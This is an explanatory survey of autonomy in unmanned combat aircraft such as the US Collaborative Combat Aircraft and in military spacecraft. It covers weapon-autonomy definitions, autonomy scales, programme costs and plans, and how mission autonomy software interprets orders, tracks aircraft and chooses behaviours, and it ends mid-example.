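# Autonomy in Unmanned Combat Aircraft and Military Space Vehicles

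## The vehicles and what autonomy means in them

An unmanned combat aircraft is a reusable aircraft with no crew aboard, built to carry weapons or support air combat. The military space vehicles that raise similar questions are reusable spaceplanes and satellites that manoeuvre near other satellites, which are also uncrewed. The people responsible for these vehicles are far away and rely on a radio link that can drop out or that an enemy can jam. Engineers have therefore moved some decisions into software aboard the vehicle. This is usually called "autonomy", a term people use for tasks as different as holding a heading and selecting an aircraft to shoot at.

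### Unmanned combat aircraft

The main American programme is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) describes CCAs as jet-powered, semi-autonomous aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. The first prototypes were General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which began flight tests in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which followed in October. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026.

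Both aircraft have since fired a missile. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that the missile was inert and the target was digital rather than a real aircraft. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that the YFQ-42A had later fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, also at a digital target.

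Armed drones are much older than this, but the familiar ones, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, are remotely piloted aircraft, which a person on the ground continuously flies or directs over a data link. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), includes a broader term in its glossary, "remotely operated platform", which covers any vehicle on land, at sea, in the air or in space that an operator elsewhere actively controls.

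A cruise missile also flies without a pilot, often for hundreds of kilometres, but it destroys itself in the attack. Its users normally set the target before launch. A loitering munition is also used only once, but it can circle over an area until a target appears and then dive on it.

Autonomous targeting appeared first in these expendable weapons. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy could find and attack radar emitters by itself, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's technical definition. The crew of a Reaper, a far larger and more expensive aircraft, still chooses its targets, so an aircraft's sophistication is a poor guide to whether a person chooses what it attacks.

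### Military space vehicles

The best-known spaceplane is the US X-37B. It launches on a rocket, stays in orbit for months or years, and lands on a runway with nobody aboard. China also flies a reusable spacecraft and has published very little about it.

The other kind of vehicle is a satellite that performs rendezvous and proximity operations (RPO), in which one spacecraft moves close to another to inspect, service, follow or threaten it. For example, the United States keeps a group of inspection satellites (GSSAP) near the geosynchronous belt, the ring of orbits about 36,000 kilometres up where many communications and early-warning satellites sit.

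Neither kind of space vehicle has to carry a weapon, and this affects which rules and definitions apply. The Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms from Directive 3000.09, however autonomous they are. A satellite that follows another country's satellite entirely under its own control therefore falls outside the US weapon categories, provided that it is unarmed. (Being armed does not require explosives. The directive covers non-kinetic force as well, meaning force without a physical projectile or blast.)

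### Flying, carrying out a mission, using force

There is no agreed line between automation and autonomy. A workable distinction is that an automated system carries out steps its designers specified in advance for conditions they listed, while an autonomous system starts from a goal and computes the steps itself, within limits that people set. An autopilot that holds an altitude is automated. Software that is ordered to patrol an area and replans the patrol when one of four aircraft turns back is autonomous by this definition. The distinction does not depend on machine learning, because programmers can write such a planner by hand, and a trained network that only labels photographs does no planning.

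Autonomy software in a combat aircraft can be divided into two layers. Flight autonomy keeps the vehicle stable and on its path, including during take-off and landing. Mission autonomy turns a tactical order into manoeuvres, sensor use and coordination with other vehicles. On the YFQ-44A, different companies can supply the two layers. MilitaryLeak's *YFQ-44A flies with mission autonomy software from Anduril, Shield AI* (2026) relays Anduril's account of how its engineers and those of Shield AI, another American defence company, integrated Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, with the aircraft's flight control software. They tested the combination in simulation, then with real hardware connected, then in the air, where Anduril reports that Hivemind took the aircraft through a series of test points.

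Authority over weapons is a permission, not a layer of software. Selecting a target and applying force to it are the critical functions of a weapon, and an armed force can withhold them from software that is technically able to perform them. Accurate descriptions of the same drone's autonomy can therefore differ. Just Security reports, for example, that Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator who supervises and can intervene, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement.

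### The US weapon categories and the "loop"

The glossary of Directive 3000.09 contains three categories, which also help to determine which weapons need special approval from senior officials.

- **Autonomous weapon system:** any weapon which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- **Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system:** an autonomous weapon system "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
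- **Semi-autonomous weapon system:** any weapon which, after activation, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups", where these are targets "that have been selected by an operator".

This wording dates from January 2023 and may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days from June 2026 to issue an update.

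Supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, even though a person can stop them. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator chooses its targets, so the classification depends on how "target" and "target group" are defined. The Department of Defense counts a discrete group, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, as something an operator can select, but not a class, such as every aircraft of a certain model.

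Some cases are hard to classify. Just Security imagines a brigade launching a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, which killed three civilians on 6 July 2026, raises a related difficulty. According to a New York Times investigation recounted in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), operators directed a Russian drone towards the station, and its software then selected a specific object there, probably propane tanks. Whether a person or software selected the target therefore depends on whether the target was the station or the propane tanks.

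Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe autonomy by where the human stands in relation to a loop. A machine with a human "in the loop" waits for a person's approval, while one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" most closely to the operator-supervised one. An autonomous weapon that nobody can stop once it is active leaves the human "out of the loop".

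An operator must select a semi-autonomous weapon's target, but no one has to approve the shot at the moment of firing. The Department of Defense lists the "timing of when to fire" among the tasks that software may perform in such a weapon. It also counts homing missiles that lock on after launch, when an operator can no longer approve the shot, as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use them in a way that maximizes the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets.

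The Air Force has promised more human control over CCAs than the category requires. Only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, according to *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), a news release on DVIDS, the US military's media service.

People also use the loop terms differently. Outlook India notes that they are not agreed legal classes, and governments are still negotiating a definition of autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 distinguishes systems by who initiates the action. According to Bloomberg's account in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it contrasts loop systems "in which a human initiates actions" with future ones in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. Software that proposes a target and waits for human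 approval would usually count as having a human in the loop, but this is much less clear under the doctrine because the software acts first.

### Scales of autonomy

Spacecraft engineers have their own scale of autonomy, which is unrelated to weapons. It exists because a spacecraft is often out of contact with its ground stations and has to keep working, or at least survive, until contact resumes. ECSS (2025), the European Cooperation for Space Standardization's current standard on operating uncrewed spacecraft, defines four levels of autonomy in mission execution.

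| Level | ECSS description | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | "Mission execution under ground control; limited on-board capability for safety issues" | Controllers command the spacecraft in real time; stored commands cover only safety |
| E2 | "Execution of pre-planned, ground-defined, mission operations on-board" | The spacecraft works through a timetable of commands that controllers have loaded |
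| E3 | "Execution of adaptive mission operations on-board" | Events aboard trigger procedures without a command from the ground |
| E4 | "Execution of goal-oriented mission operations on-board" | The software re-plans the mission to reach a goal |

Automation becomes autonomy somewhere between E2, where people specify every action and its time, and E4, where they specify the goal.

ECSS grades data storage on a separate scale, D1 to D2, and treats fault handling separately from both scales. A satellite that only follows a timetable (E2) must still detect its own failures and be able to survive in a protective "safe mode" for a set number of days without help from the ground. Controllers can turn each autonomous function on or off. In normal operating modes, a function they have turned off stays off until they turn it back on.

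The scale also does not measure how dangerous a satellite is. An E4 satellite might reschedule its photographs of crops to avoid clouds, while controllers could steer an E1 satellite into another country's spacecraft by sending each command themselves.

The best-known general scale is older than any of these vehicles. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were studying remotely controlled machines for undersea work, and they set out ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer:

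1. The person does the whole job, up to handing it over for the computer to carry out.
2. The computer works out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one.
4. The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
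7. The computer does the whole job and reports afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program judges that the person should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it.

On Sheridan's scale, "in the loop" is level 5 and "on the loop" is level 6. The scale works well for a single decision but causes problems when one number is used to rate an entire machine. Sheridan later moved away from that use, and in 2000 he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed grading four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting.

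### One aircraft, function by function

The YFQ-44A shows why they were right to do so. The table combines accounts of its first flight in October 2025 and its missile shot in July 2026.

| Function | Who does it, according to public accounts | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Software, after an operator presses a button | Gives the order, then on the loop |
| Route | Software, following a mission plan | On the loop |
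| Sensor search | Software, in a test with a digital target | On the loop |
| Target identification | No clear public account | Unknown |
| Target selection | An operator, if the aircraft stays within the semi-autonomous category | In the loop |
| Weapon release | An operator gives the fire order; software runs the release sequence | In the loop |
| Return and landing | Software, at the push of a button | Gives the order, then on the loop |

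The evidence for these rows is uneven. The flying rows rely on Anduril's account, reported by Janes, that an operator launched the aircraft with a button press and supervised while it flew its path and landed by itself. *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, noted that the Air Force gave little detail of its own about that flight.

New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that software searched for the target, locked on and computed an intercept for the missile shot, and that the only human intervention was the order to fire. The article's details are not all reliable. It calls the missile live, although the Air Force spokesperson called it inert, and it says US protocol forbids autonomous weapon release, which Directive 3000.09 does not do. Because the target was digital, the test could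 show little about whether the aircraft can tell an enemy from an airliner, which is the hard part of identification.

Two aircraft can receive the same overall autonomy score even though a person chooses the target and orders weapon release in only one of them. If software also handled identification on this aircraft, it would perform five of the seven functions, and a person would keep target selection and the release order. On a second aircraft, a person might take off and land by hand while software does everything in between, including choosing the target and firing. Software would again perform five of the seven functions, but under US policy the first aircraft is a semi-autonomous weapon system and the second is an autonomous one. Any single number will hide this difference unless it gives the critical functions special weight, and naming the functions would be simpler than weighting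 them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that critics and regulators of military AI should name the particular system and its use, because objections to one type often do not apply to another.

The word "semi-autonomous" causes the same confusion because it has two meanings in the CCA programme. As a weapon category, it means that an operator selects the targets, even if the aircraft takes off, navigates, manoeuvres and lands without manual control. Anduril used the word in a different sense for the first flight of the YFQ-44A, which involved no target selection. It meant that the aircraft flew with a supervisor "on the loop" and no operator using a stick and throttle. This second sense does not apply to every flight in the programme. Defense One (2025) reported that the YFQ-42A's first flight, two months earlier, was not semi-autonomous, although the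 Air Force describes CCAs in general as semi-autonomous systems.

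## What air forces want from unmanned combat aircraft

The US Air Force is giving software so much of the flying because it wants more combat aircraft than it can afford to buy as crewed planes. In 2021 General Mark Kelly, then head of its Air Combat Command, said that the existing fighters would not succeed in plausible scenarios for a war with China over Taiwan. *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a 2024 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that by 2022 the Air Force's fleet was less than half its 1990 size and roughly 80 per cent of its fighters had passed their designed service lives. These figures come from the Mitchell Institute, which belongs to an association that campaigns for air power. Ordering more F-35s would relieve the shortage slowly, since each one arrives two or three years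 after the order and the supply chain can support only about 150 a year.

### More aircraft for the money

An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat, oxygen supply or cockpit displays. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), Air Force officials have estimated that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. They also expect savings after the purchase. Fighter pilots have to fly often to stay proficient, but people could learn to work with CCAs largely in simulators, so the aircraft would fly less and wear out more slowly.

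The price target has risen far above the $3 million per aircraft that an Air Force research programme aimed for before the CCA. By 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, was estimating $25–30 million and opposing attempts in Congress to restore the old target. In March 2026 the head of the CCA programme, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, said the cost was running below $30 million (Military Times, *From prototypes to production*, 2026). In September Defense Daily's *USAF Discussing CCA, Increment 2 Attributes* gave the Air Force's latest estimate as $20 million, but this covers only the air vehicle, not mission-specific equipment.

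That equipment can cost more than the airframe. General Atomics puts the price of an MQ-9A Reaper at about $16 million, while the Air Force says a fully equipped one can cost up to $50 million. The $20 million figure for a CCA is therefore best read as a minimum. For comparison, CSIS puts the price of F-35s recently bought by the United States at $80–110 million each.

Outsiders cannot yet check any of the CCA prices. The Air Force disclosed neither the value of the June 2026 production contracts nor how many aircraft each company would build, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) gives an estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150 aircraft, or $30 million each. However, the analysts derived it from Kendall's original target, so it doesn't confirm that the companies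 have met that target.

A large fleet also needs software that lets one person direct several aircraft. The long-term goal of 1,000 CCAs was based on two for each of about 500 advanced fighters, and Military Times reports that testing and simulation suggest one pilot could manage three to five. A pilot cannot fly that many jets by hand while also flying a fighter, so the pilot has to give each CCA a task and leave the manoeuvres to its software. The trade site ExecutiveGov reports that an F-22 pilot did this in October 2026, but with only one CCA, a YFQ-44A. There is little public evidence from real flights that one pilot can manage three to five.

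### Aircraft that commanders can afford to lose

Air forces call an aircraft "attritable" if they want it back but can accept losing it. A commander could send one towards air defences that would be too dangerous for a crew. The software must then be able to handle losses. If an enemy shoots down two aircraft in a group of four, the other two have to take over the lost pair's search area, possibly before anyone on the ground knows what has happened.

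The war with Iran in 2026 showed why this goal appeals to the Air Force and how expensive it can be. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Congress that the remotely piloted Reaper was perhaps the campaign's most valuable player. Military Times' *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the ‘MVP’ of Epic Fury as lawmakers press* (2026) reported that 24 Reapers were lost in it. At up to $50 million each, they cost as much as $1.2 billion, more than the Air Force was requesting to buy its first CCAs. By September, Defense Daily was reporting at least 45 lost in the Middle East, including in operations against Iran.

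These losses show that an aircraft without a crew can still be too expensive to treat as expendable. When asked about replacing Reapers with a newer, more expensive version, Wilsbach objected to the cost of having one shot down. The losses do not show that more autonomous aircraft would have survived. The Reaper is a slow propeller aircraft, and Military Times attributes its losses to modern air defences rather than to failures of its radio link.

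The same objection applies to the CCA at $20 million or more. The Air Force is also planning a cheaper aircraft, the Massed Modular Aircraft (MMA), to succeed the Reaper. AVweb's *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032* reports that the MMA should cost half as much as a CCA and about a tenth as much as a modern crewed fighter. Wilsbach has said he has not decided whether the next generation of CCAs will be more expendable or more sophisticated than the first.

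### Longer reach, with sensors and missiles out in front

China's long-range missiles and air defences make it dangerous to base or fly aircraft near its coast. The US Air Force therefore wants collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) that can operate from scattered bases and fly ahead of crewed fighters. According to an old headline in a news digest from AIAA, the American aerospace engineers' society, early CCAs would match or exceed the range of fighters.

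In late 2026, two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As left Nevada for an exercise in Florida, a trip of about 1,785 miles (2,900 kilometres), according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to Florida's Emerald Flag exercise*, which relays a report by The War Zone. The trip is the best public hint of the two types' actual range, because the aircraft cannot refuel in flight as currently built. But the Air Force did not disclose the route, and a one-way trip is weak evidence of how far either type could fly with missiles, fight, and return.

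A CCA flying ahead of the crewed fighters can also search for the enemy on their behalf. A radar gives away its position whenever it transmits, so the fighters can keep their own radars off and still receive a picture of the enemy from the CCA. The CCA can carry extra missiles too, which gives the formation more shots without more pilots. Wilsbach has suggested that CCAs would help simply by confusing the enemy with more targets to sort out.

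The first generation will do a fairly narrow version of this job. FlightGlobal (2026) says its initial mission software is limited to using air-to-air weapons and communicating with crewed aircraft, which includes taking instructions from their pilots and returning sensor data. Even this requires the aircraft to hold a useful position relative to a fighter that may turn without warning. The aircraft must also choose which sensor data to send, because a weak or intermittent link may not carry all of it.

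The two designs make different trade-offs. General Atomics based its aircraft on an experimental jet that favoured endurance over speed and agility, and its internal weapons bay makes it harder to detect on radar. Anduril's aircraft carries its missiles externally (Indian Defense News, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History*, 2026).

### Why not fly them from the ground?

Remote piloting already works, as the Reaper's record over Iran shows, but delay, jamming and staffing make it a poor fit for the goals above.

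A Reaper crew far from the battlefield usually controls the aircraft through a communications satellite about 36,000 kilometres up. Video travels from the aircraft up to the satellite and down to the crew, and the crew's command returns the same way. The round trip is at least 144,000 kilometres, which takes almost half a second at the speed of light, and processing adds more delay. This hardly matters when a Reaper is circling over a road, but it matters a great deal in air combat. Two fighters approaching head-on at 300 metres per second each would come nearly 300 metres closer before the crew's reaction to an image could reach the aircraft.

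A direct radio link has almost no delay, but its range ends near the horizon, roughly 450 kilometres away for a ground antenna and an aircraft at 12,000 metres. Putting the controller in a nearby fighter solves the distance problem but adds to the controller's workload, since they must also fly the fighter.

Remote flying also depends on an almost continuous flow of video in one direction and commands in the other. An enemy does not need to decode this traffic, only to drown it in noise. A remotely piloted aircraft that loses its link will typically follow a stored routine, such as circling or returning to base, so a jammer can take it out of the fight without firing at it. An aircraft with mission autonomy needs much less communication. A short message can assign it a patrol area, and it can continue the patrol while it waits for the next gap in the jamming. (Jammers also attack satellite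 navigation, so the aircraft needs another way to work out where it is.)

Staffing is a simpler problem. A Reaper normally needs a pilot and a sensor operator throughout its flight. At that ratio, 500 CCAs flying at once would need 1,000 people at the controls, plus others to relieve them on long missions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) worked on both jamming and staffing in an earlier project called CODE, which aimed to let one operator supervise several unmanned aircraft in airspace contested by an enemy.

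An autonomous aircraft still needs a communications link if a person must approve each use of force. A jammed CCA could still navigate, search and return to base, but it could not receive permission to fire at a newly discovered target. More effective jamming therefore strengthens the military argument for letting software choose targets. CSIS points out that moving from human target selection to a fully autonomous weapon "could be a relatively minor software update" in engineering terms, although getting official approval would be much harder.

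### From lone bombers to companions

The first jet projects of this kind had a different purpose. Boeing's X-45A, which first flew in 2002, was a demonstrator for an aircraft that would attack air defences ahead of crewed strikes. In a 2005 test, two X-45As determined which was better placed to attack a simulated air-defence site, and an operator on the ground then approved the attack. The Air Force now promises the same division of labour for CCAs.

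The Pentagon ended the joint programme behind the X-45 in 2006. The US Navy continued with Northrop Grumman's X-47B, which achieved two difficult feats of flight autonomy: it landed itself on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and took fuel from a tanker in flight in 2015. But the Navy then chose to develop an unmanned tanker, the MQ-25, rather than a bomber. In Europe, the French-led nEUROn flew in 2012 and Britain's Taranis in 2013. Both were tailless stealth demonstrators for strike missions, and neither entered production.

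An unmanned aircraft that attacks alone deep inside enemy territory needs stealth and range, which are expensive, and it would often be out of contact when someone should approve its target. Flying with crewed fighters eases both problems. The unmanned aircraft can be simpler because it doesn't have to do the whole mission, and the person giving it orders is much closer.

American research moved in this direction during the 2010s. CSIS traces the CCA to six projects, including CODE and DARPA's work on software for dogfights. A third project, an Air Force effort to build cheap jets, produced Kratos' XQ-58 Valkyrie, and a fourth led to the experimental jet on which General Atomics based its CCA. CSIS calculated in 2024 that the CCA program would spend more in its first two years than all six projects had spent in a decade.

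The older idea persists. Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* links Northrop Grumman's newer YFQ-48A to experience with the X-47B and the B-21 bomber, though this is the trade site's inference. French plans for a companion to the Rafale fighter draw openly on nEUROn.

### The American plan

In January 2024 the Air Force gave design contracts to Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. That April it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the prototypes, which flew in 2025. It awarded the production contracts on 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. The production aircraft are called the FQ-42A Vengeance and FQ-44A Fury, without the "Y" that marks a prototype.

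The Air Force is buying the mission software separately. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six companies that may compete over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money for the first of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives its operators a useful combat capability.

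This competition depends on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), the government's standard interface between mission software and an aircraft. Because every supplier must comply with it, the Air Force can in principle replace the software without replacing the jet. According to CSIS, engineers could also update other modules without changing the software certified for safe flight. That would speed up improvements, and an aircraft's autonomy could change substantially during its life without any change in its appearance.

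The Air Force expects to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade. According to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026), Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink announced in September 2026 that at least 500 would be in service by 2032. The eventual goal is about 1,000. Going from 150 to 500 in two or three years would require roughly 115 to 175 deliveries a year. Anduril told Defense Daily that it aims to build 150 a year, but that is its planned factory output, and analysts expect the 2027 budget request to fund only about 30.

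That request contains $996.5 million for procurement and about $1.37 billion for research and development. Congress had not approved the request when Meink announced the 2032 goal. MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* reports that temporary legislation was holding most spending near 2026 levels until 11 December. (The 1,000 in that headline is 500 CCAs plus 500 MMAs, not the long-term CCA fleet.) Representative John Garamendi had already complained in May that the money did not match the Air Force's enthusiasm. He contrasted $1.4 billion for CCAs with $7.4 billion for F-35s and $5 billion for the F-47, a new crewed fighter.

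The plan is also ahead of the Air Force's operational experience. In spring 2026 the service had not decided who would maintain the aircraft or how pilots would train with them. As of September it had never used CCAs in an exercise with large mixed forces; the Florida exercise, due in December, was to be the first. It is already preparing a second generation, Increment 2. *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force's next robot-wingman* (Novelly, 2026) reported that as many as six designs could advance and that the concept phase could end by May 2027.

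### Other countries' aircraft

Other governments describe similar goals, but most of the public evidence about their aircraft comes from organizations with a reason to promote them. For Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat it comes from Boeing and the Australian government, and for Turkey's Kizilelma from its maker, Baykar. Russia's Defence Ministry and Chinese state media are the main sources for those countries' aircraft. Outsiders can often confirm that an aircraft exists and flies, but rarely what its software decides, so the last column of the table separates these two kinds of claim.

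| Aircraft | Stated purpose | Stated human role | Who makes the claim | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US FQ-42A and FQ-44A | Extend the sensors and weapons of crewed fighters, starting with air combat | A pilot gives orders; a person decides on weapon release | US Air Force and the makers | Flight: yes, from public flight trackers. Division of work with the software: no |
| Australia's MQ-28 | Add sensors and weapons to a team with crewed aircraft | Crew in another aircraft supervise it and authorise an attack | Boeing and the Australian government | Flight: yes. Division of work: no |
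| Turkey's Kizilelma | Air combat and strike, including from a short-deck ship | Operators on the ground command it; software can take off, land and hold formation | Baykar | Flight: yes. Performance of the software: no |
| Russia's S-70 | Strike, and extending the radar coverage of the Su-57 fighter | Unclear; Russia reported an autonomous flight with an Su-57 in 2019 | Russian Defence Ministry | Aircraft and its presence over Ukraine: yes, from wreckage. Autonomy: no |
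| China's GJ-11 | Strike and reconnaissance, shown flying with the J-20 fighter | No clear public account | Chinese state media | Aircraft: yes, from satellite images. Control by a J-20 crew: no |
| Newer Chinese jets in Beijing's 2025 parade | Air combat, alone or beside crewed fighters | No clear public account | Chinese state media | Public display: yes. Combat capability: no |
| France's planned Rafale companion | Stealthy support for the Rafale from about 2033 | A human "in the loop" | French government and Dassault | None possible yet; it is a plan |
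| Airbus' Wingman concept | Support for crewed fighters such as the Eurofighter | A pilot in a crewed aircraft makes the final decisions | Airbus | None possible yet; it is a concept |

Descriptions of the human role differ in where the person sits as well as in what the person decides. The American plan puts the controller mainly in a fighter cockpit, but the Air Force is also testing portable ground command posts, which Air Force Materiel Command (2026) lists among the programme's milestones. Boeing says an operator aboard an E-7A, a large radar aircraft, gave the approval in an MQ-28 missile test in December 2025. An operator there doesn't have to fly a fighter and can give the decision more attention, but the arrangement depends on a link to the E-7A, which has to stay further from danger.

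Russia's S-70 provides some rare wartime evidence. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over Ukrainian-held territory, and Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage. The usual explanation is that Russia had lost control of the aircraft and wanted to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. If so, the episode illustrates two difficulties with the design goals. A broken link can still cause the loss of a large and expensive unmanned jet, and losing one over enemy territory can expose its technology even though no pilot is at risk.

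European countries may also buy American designs. General Atomics has announced plans to build variants of its CCA in Germany, according to Indian Defense News. Collins told FlightGlobal that it maintains a version of its mission software that the US government could clear for export.

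## How mission autonomy software carries out an order

A pilot directing several CCAs has time to give each one only a short order, such as "Defend this patrol area", and software has to work out the rest. The US Navy tested nearly this order on 11 December 2025 at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California, using Shield AI's Hivemind software to fly two BQM-177As, subsonic jets that normally serve as practice targets. According to the Navy's announcement, carried by Southern Maryland News Net, a virtual F/A-18 fighter directed the jets to defend set patrol locations, and they responded when two simulated enemy aircraft tried to move in.

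Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, which makes a rival product called Sidekick, publish more about what their software achieves than about how it works. Any such software has to perform the steps below in some form. The numbers are illustrative, and a real product may merge steps or take them in a different order.

### From a short order to a list of tasks

The pilot makes a few selections on a screen, and the aircraft receives a structured message with the boundary of the area to defend, the hours to defend it, the permitted altitudes and any border the aircraft must not cross. The US government publishes a common vocabulary for such messages in Open Arsenal's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026), so that equipment from different manufacturers can exchange them.

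Transmission errors are fairly easy to catch because the receiving computer can check the message and request it again. A message that arrives intact but does not match what the pilot meant is harder to catch. For example, "defend this area" could mean staying inside the area or chasing an intruder 100 kilometres beyond it. If the message has no field for how far to pursue, the programmers' choice applies instead of the pilot's.

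The software then combines the order with the aircraft's position, fuel and weapons to produce a list of tasks. Suppose the area is a circle with a radius of 40 kilometres, the aircraft is at its centre, and both the aircraft and any intruder fly at 250 metres per second. The aircraft needs 160 seconds to reach the edge. An intruder covers 40 kilometres in that time, so to meet it at the edge, the aircraft must set off when the intruder is 80 kilometres from the centre. If a person takes 20 seconds to approve the move, the request must reach them when the intruder is 85 kilometres from the centre.

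The resulting list might be to fly to the centre, search outwards, intercept any aircraft that comes within 80 kilometres and is not known to be friendly, and go home while there is enough fuel. The list depends on assumptions such as the intruder's speed. An intruder flying twice as fast would cover 80 kilometres in those 160 seconds, so the aircraft would have to react at 120 kilometres. The aircraft may also lack the fuel to carry out an order, and the software needs a way to report this instead of attempting the order anyway.

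### Building a picture of the sky

To apply the 80-kilometre rule, the software needs the positions of other aircraft. It gets them from the aircraft's own radar and infrared sensors, and from reports that other aircraft send over a data link. EX2's *XQ-67A demonstrates autonomy and datalink interoperability during flight test* cites General Atomics as saying that its experimental XQ-67A received situational data over such a link during a flight test.

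The output is a list of "tracks", each an estimate of one object's position, speed and identity, with a measure of its uncertainty. Several times a second the software predicts where each known object should be, matches the new detections to those predictions and corrects the estimates. A detection that matches no prediction may start a new track.

Matching can go wrong in two ways. The software can merge two aircraft flying close together into one track, or it can split one aircraft into two tracks because two sensors report slightly different positions for it. The second error is more likely under jamming, because aircraft that have lost satellite navigation may miscalculate their own positions and therefore the positions of everything they detect. Position data also becomes less reliable with age. An intruder flying at 250 metres per second that no sensor has detected for 30 seconds could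 be anywhere within 7.5 kilometres of its last known position.

Tests against simulated enemies mostly skip this step. A simulated aircraft reflects no radar waves and gives off no heat, so the jets at Point Mugu could get data about their opponents only from the simulation. That data has no errors unless the testers add them. The Navy's test is therefore better evidence about the later steps than about this one.

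General Atomics claims to have gone further in February 2026, when an F-22 pilot directed its MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet drone the company uses as a stand-in for future combat aircraft. In SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* (2026), the head of the company's aircraft business says the software used onboard sensors "to make independent decisions". He does not say what those decisions were, and the threats in that test were simulated too.

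### Choosing a behaviour and sharing the work

The software now has a task list and a picture of the sky, and it must choose what to do next. One common method is a behaviour tree, a set of rules arranged by priority. AeroVironment (2025), an American drone maker outside the CCA software competition, uses behaviour trees to define missions in its AVACORE software, and operators can load a new tree while the software is running. A very small tree for the patrol order could look like this:

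1. If another aircraft is dangerously close, move away from it.
2. If there is only just enough fuel to get home, go home.
3. If an aircraft that is not known to be friendly is within 80 kilometres, intercept it.
4. Otherwise, keep patrolling.

The software runs through the list from the top many times a second and acts on the first rule that applies. Each rule can contain a smaller tree. "Intercept", for example, might break down into turning towards the intruder, closing the distance and asking a person for permission to fire. Engineers can read the tree and work out in advance what the aircraft will do in a given situation, which is much harder with the neural networks that some developers use for dogfighting.

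With a single threshold, an intruder that flies back and forth across the 80-kilometre line would make the aircraft repeatedly set off and turn back. Programmers can fix this by using two thresholds, so that an intercept starts at 80 kilometres and stops only at 90. But an enemy who discovers the numbers can still use a cheap decoy to draw the aircraft away or drain its fuel. The last rule is also risky, because it covers every situation that the designers failed to imagine. If no earlier rule covers a missile attack on the aircraft's home base, for example, the aircraft will keep circling its patrol area during the attack.

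An unmanned aircraft has no pilot to explain after a flight why it turned left, so testers have to reconstruct the reason from recorded data. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes an AI assistant that the laboratory is adapting for this purpose with the Air Force's experimental CCA unit. The assistant combines the mission plan with the flight data and lets pilots ask questions about the combined data.

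With two aircraft and two intruders, the software must also divide the work. Suppose that the intercepts would take these times:

| | Intruder 1 | Intruder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 100 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Aircraft B | 110 seconds | 200 seconds |

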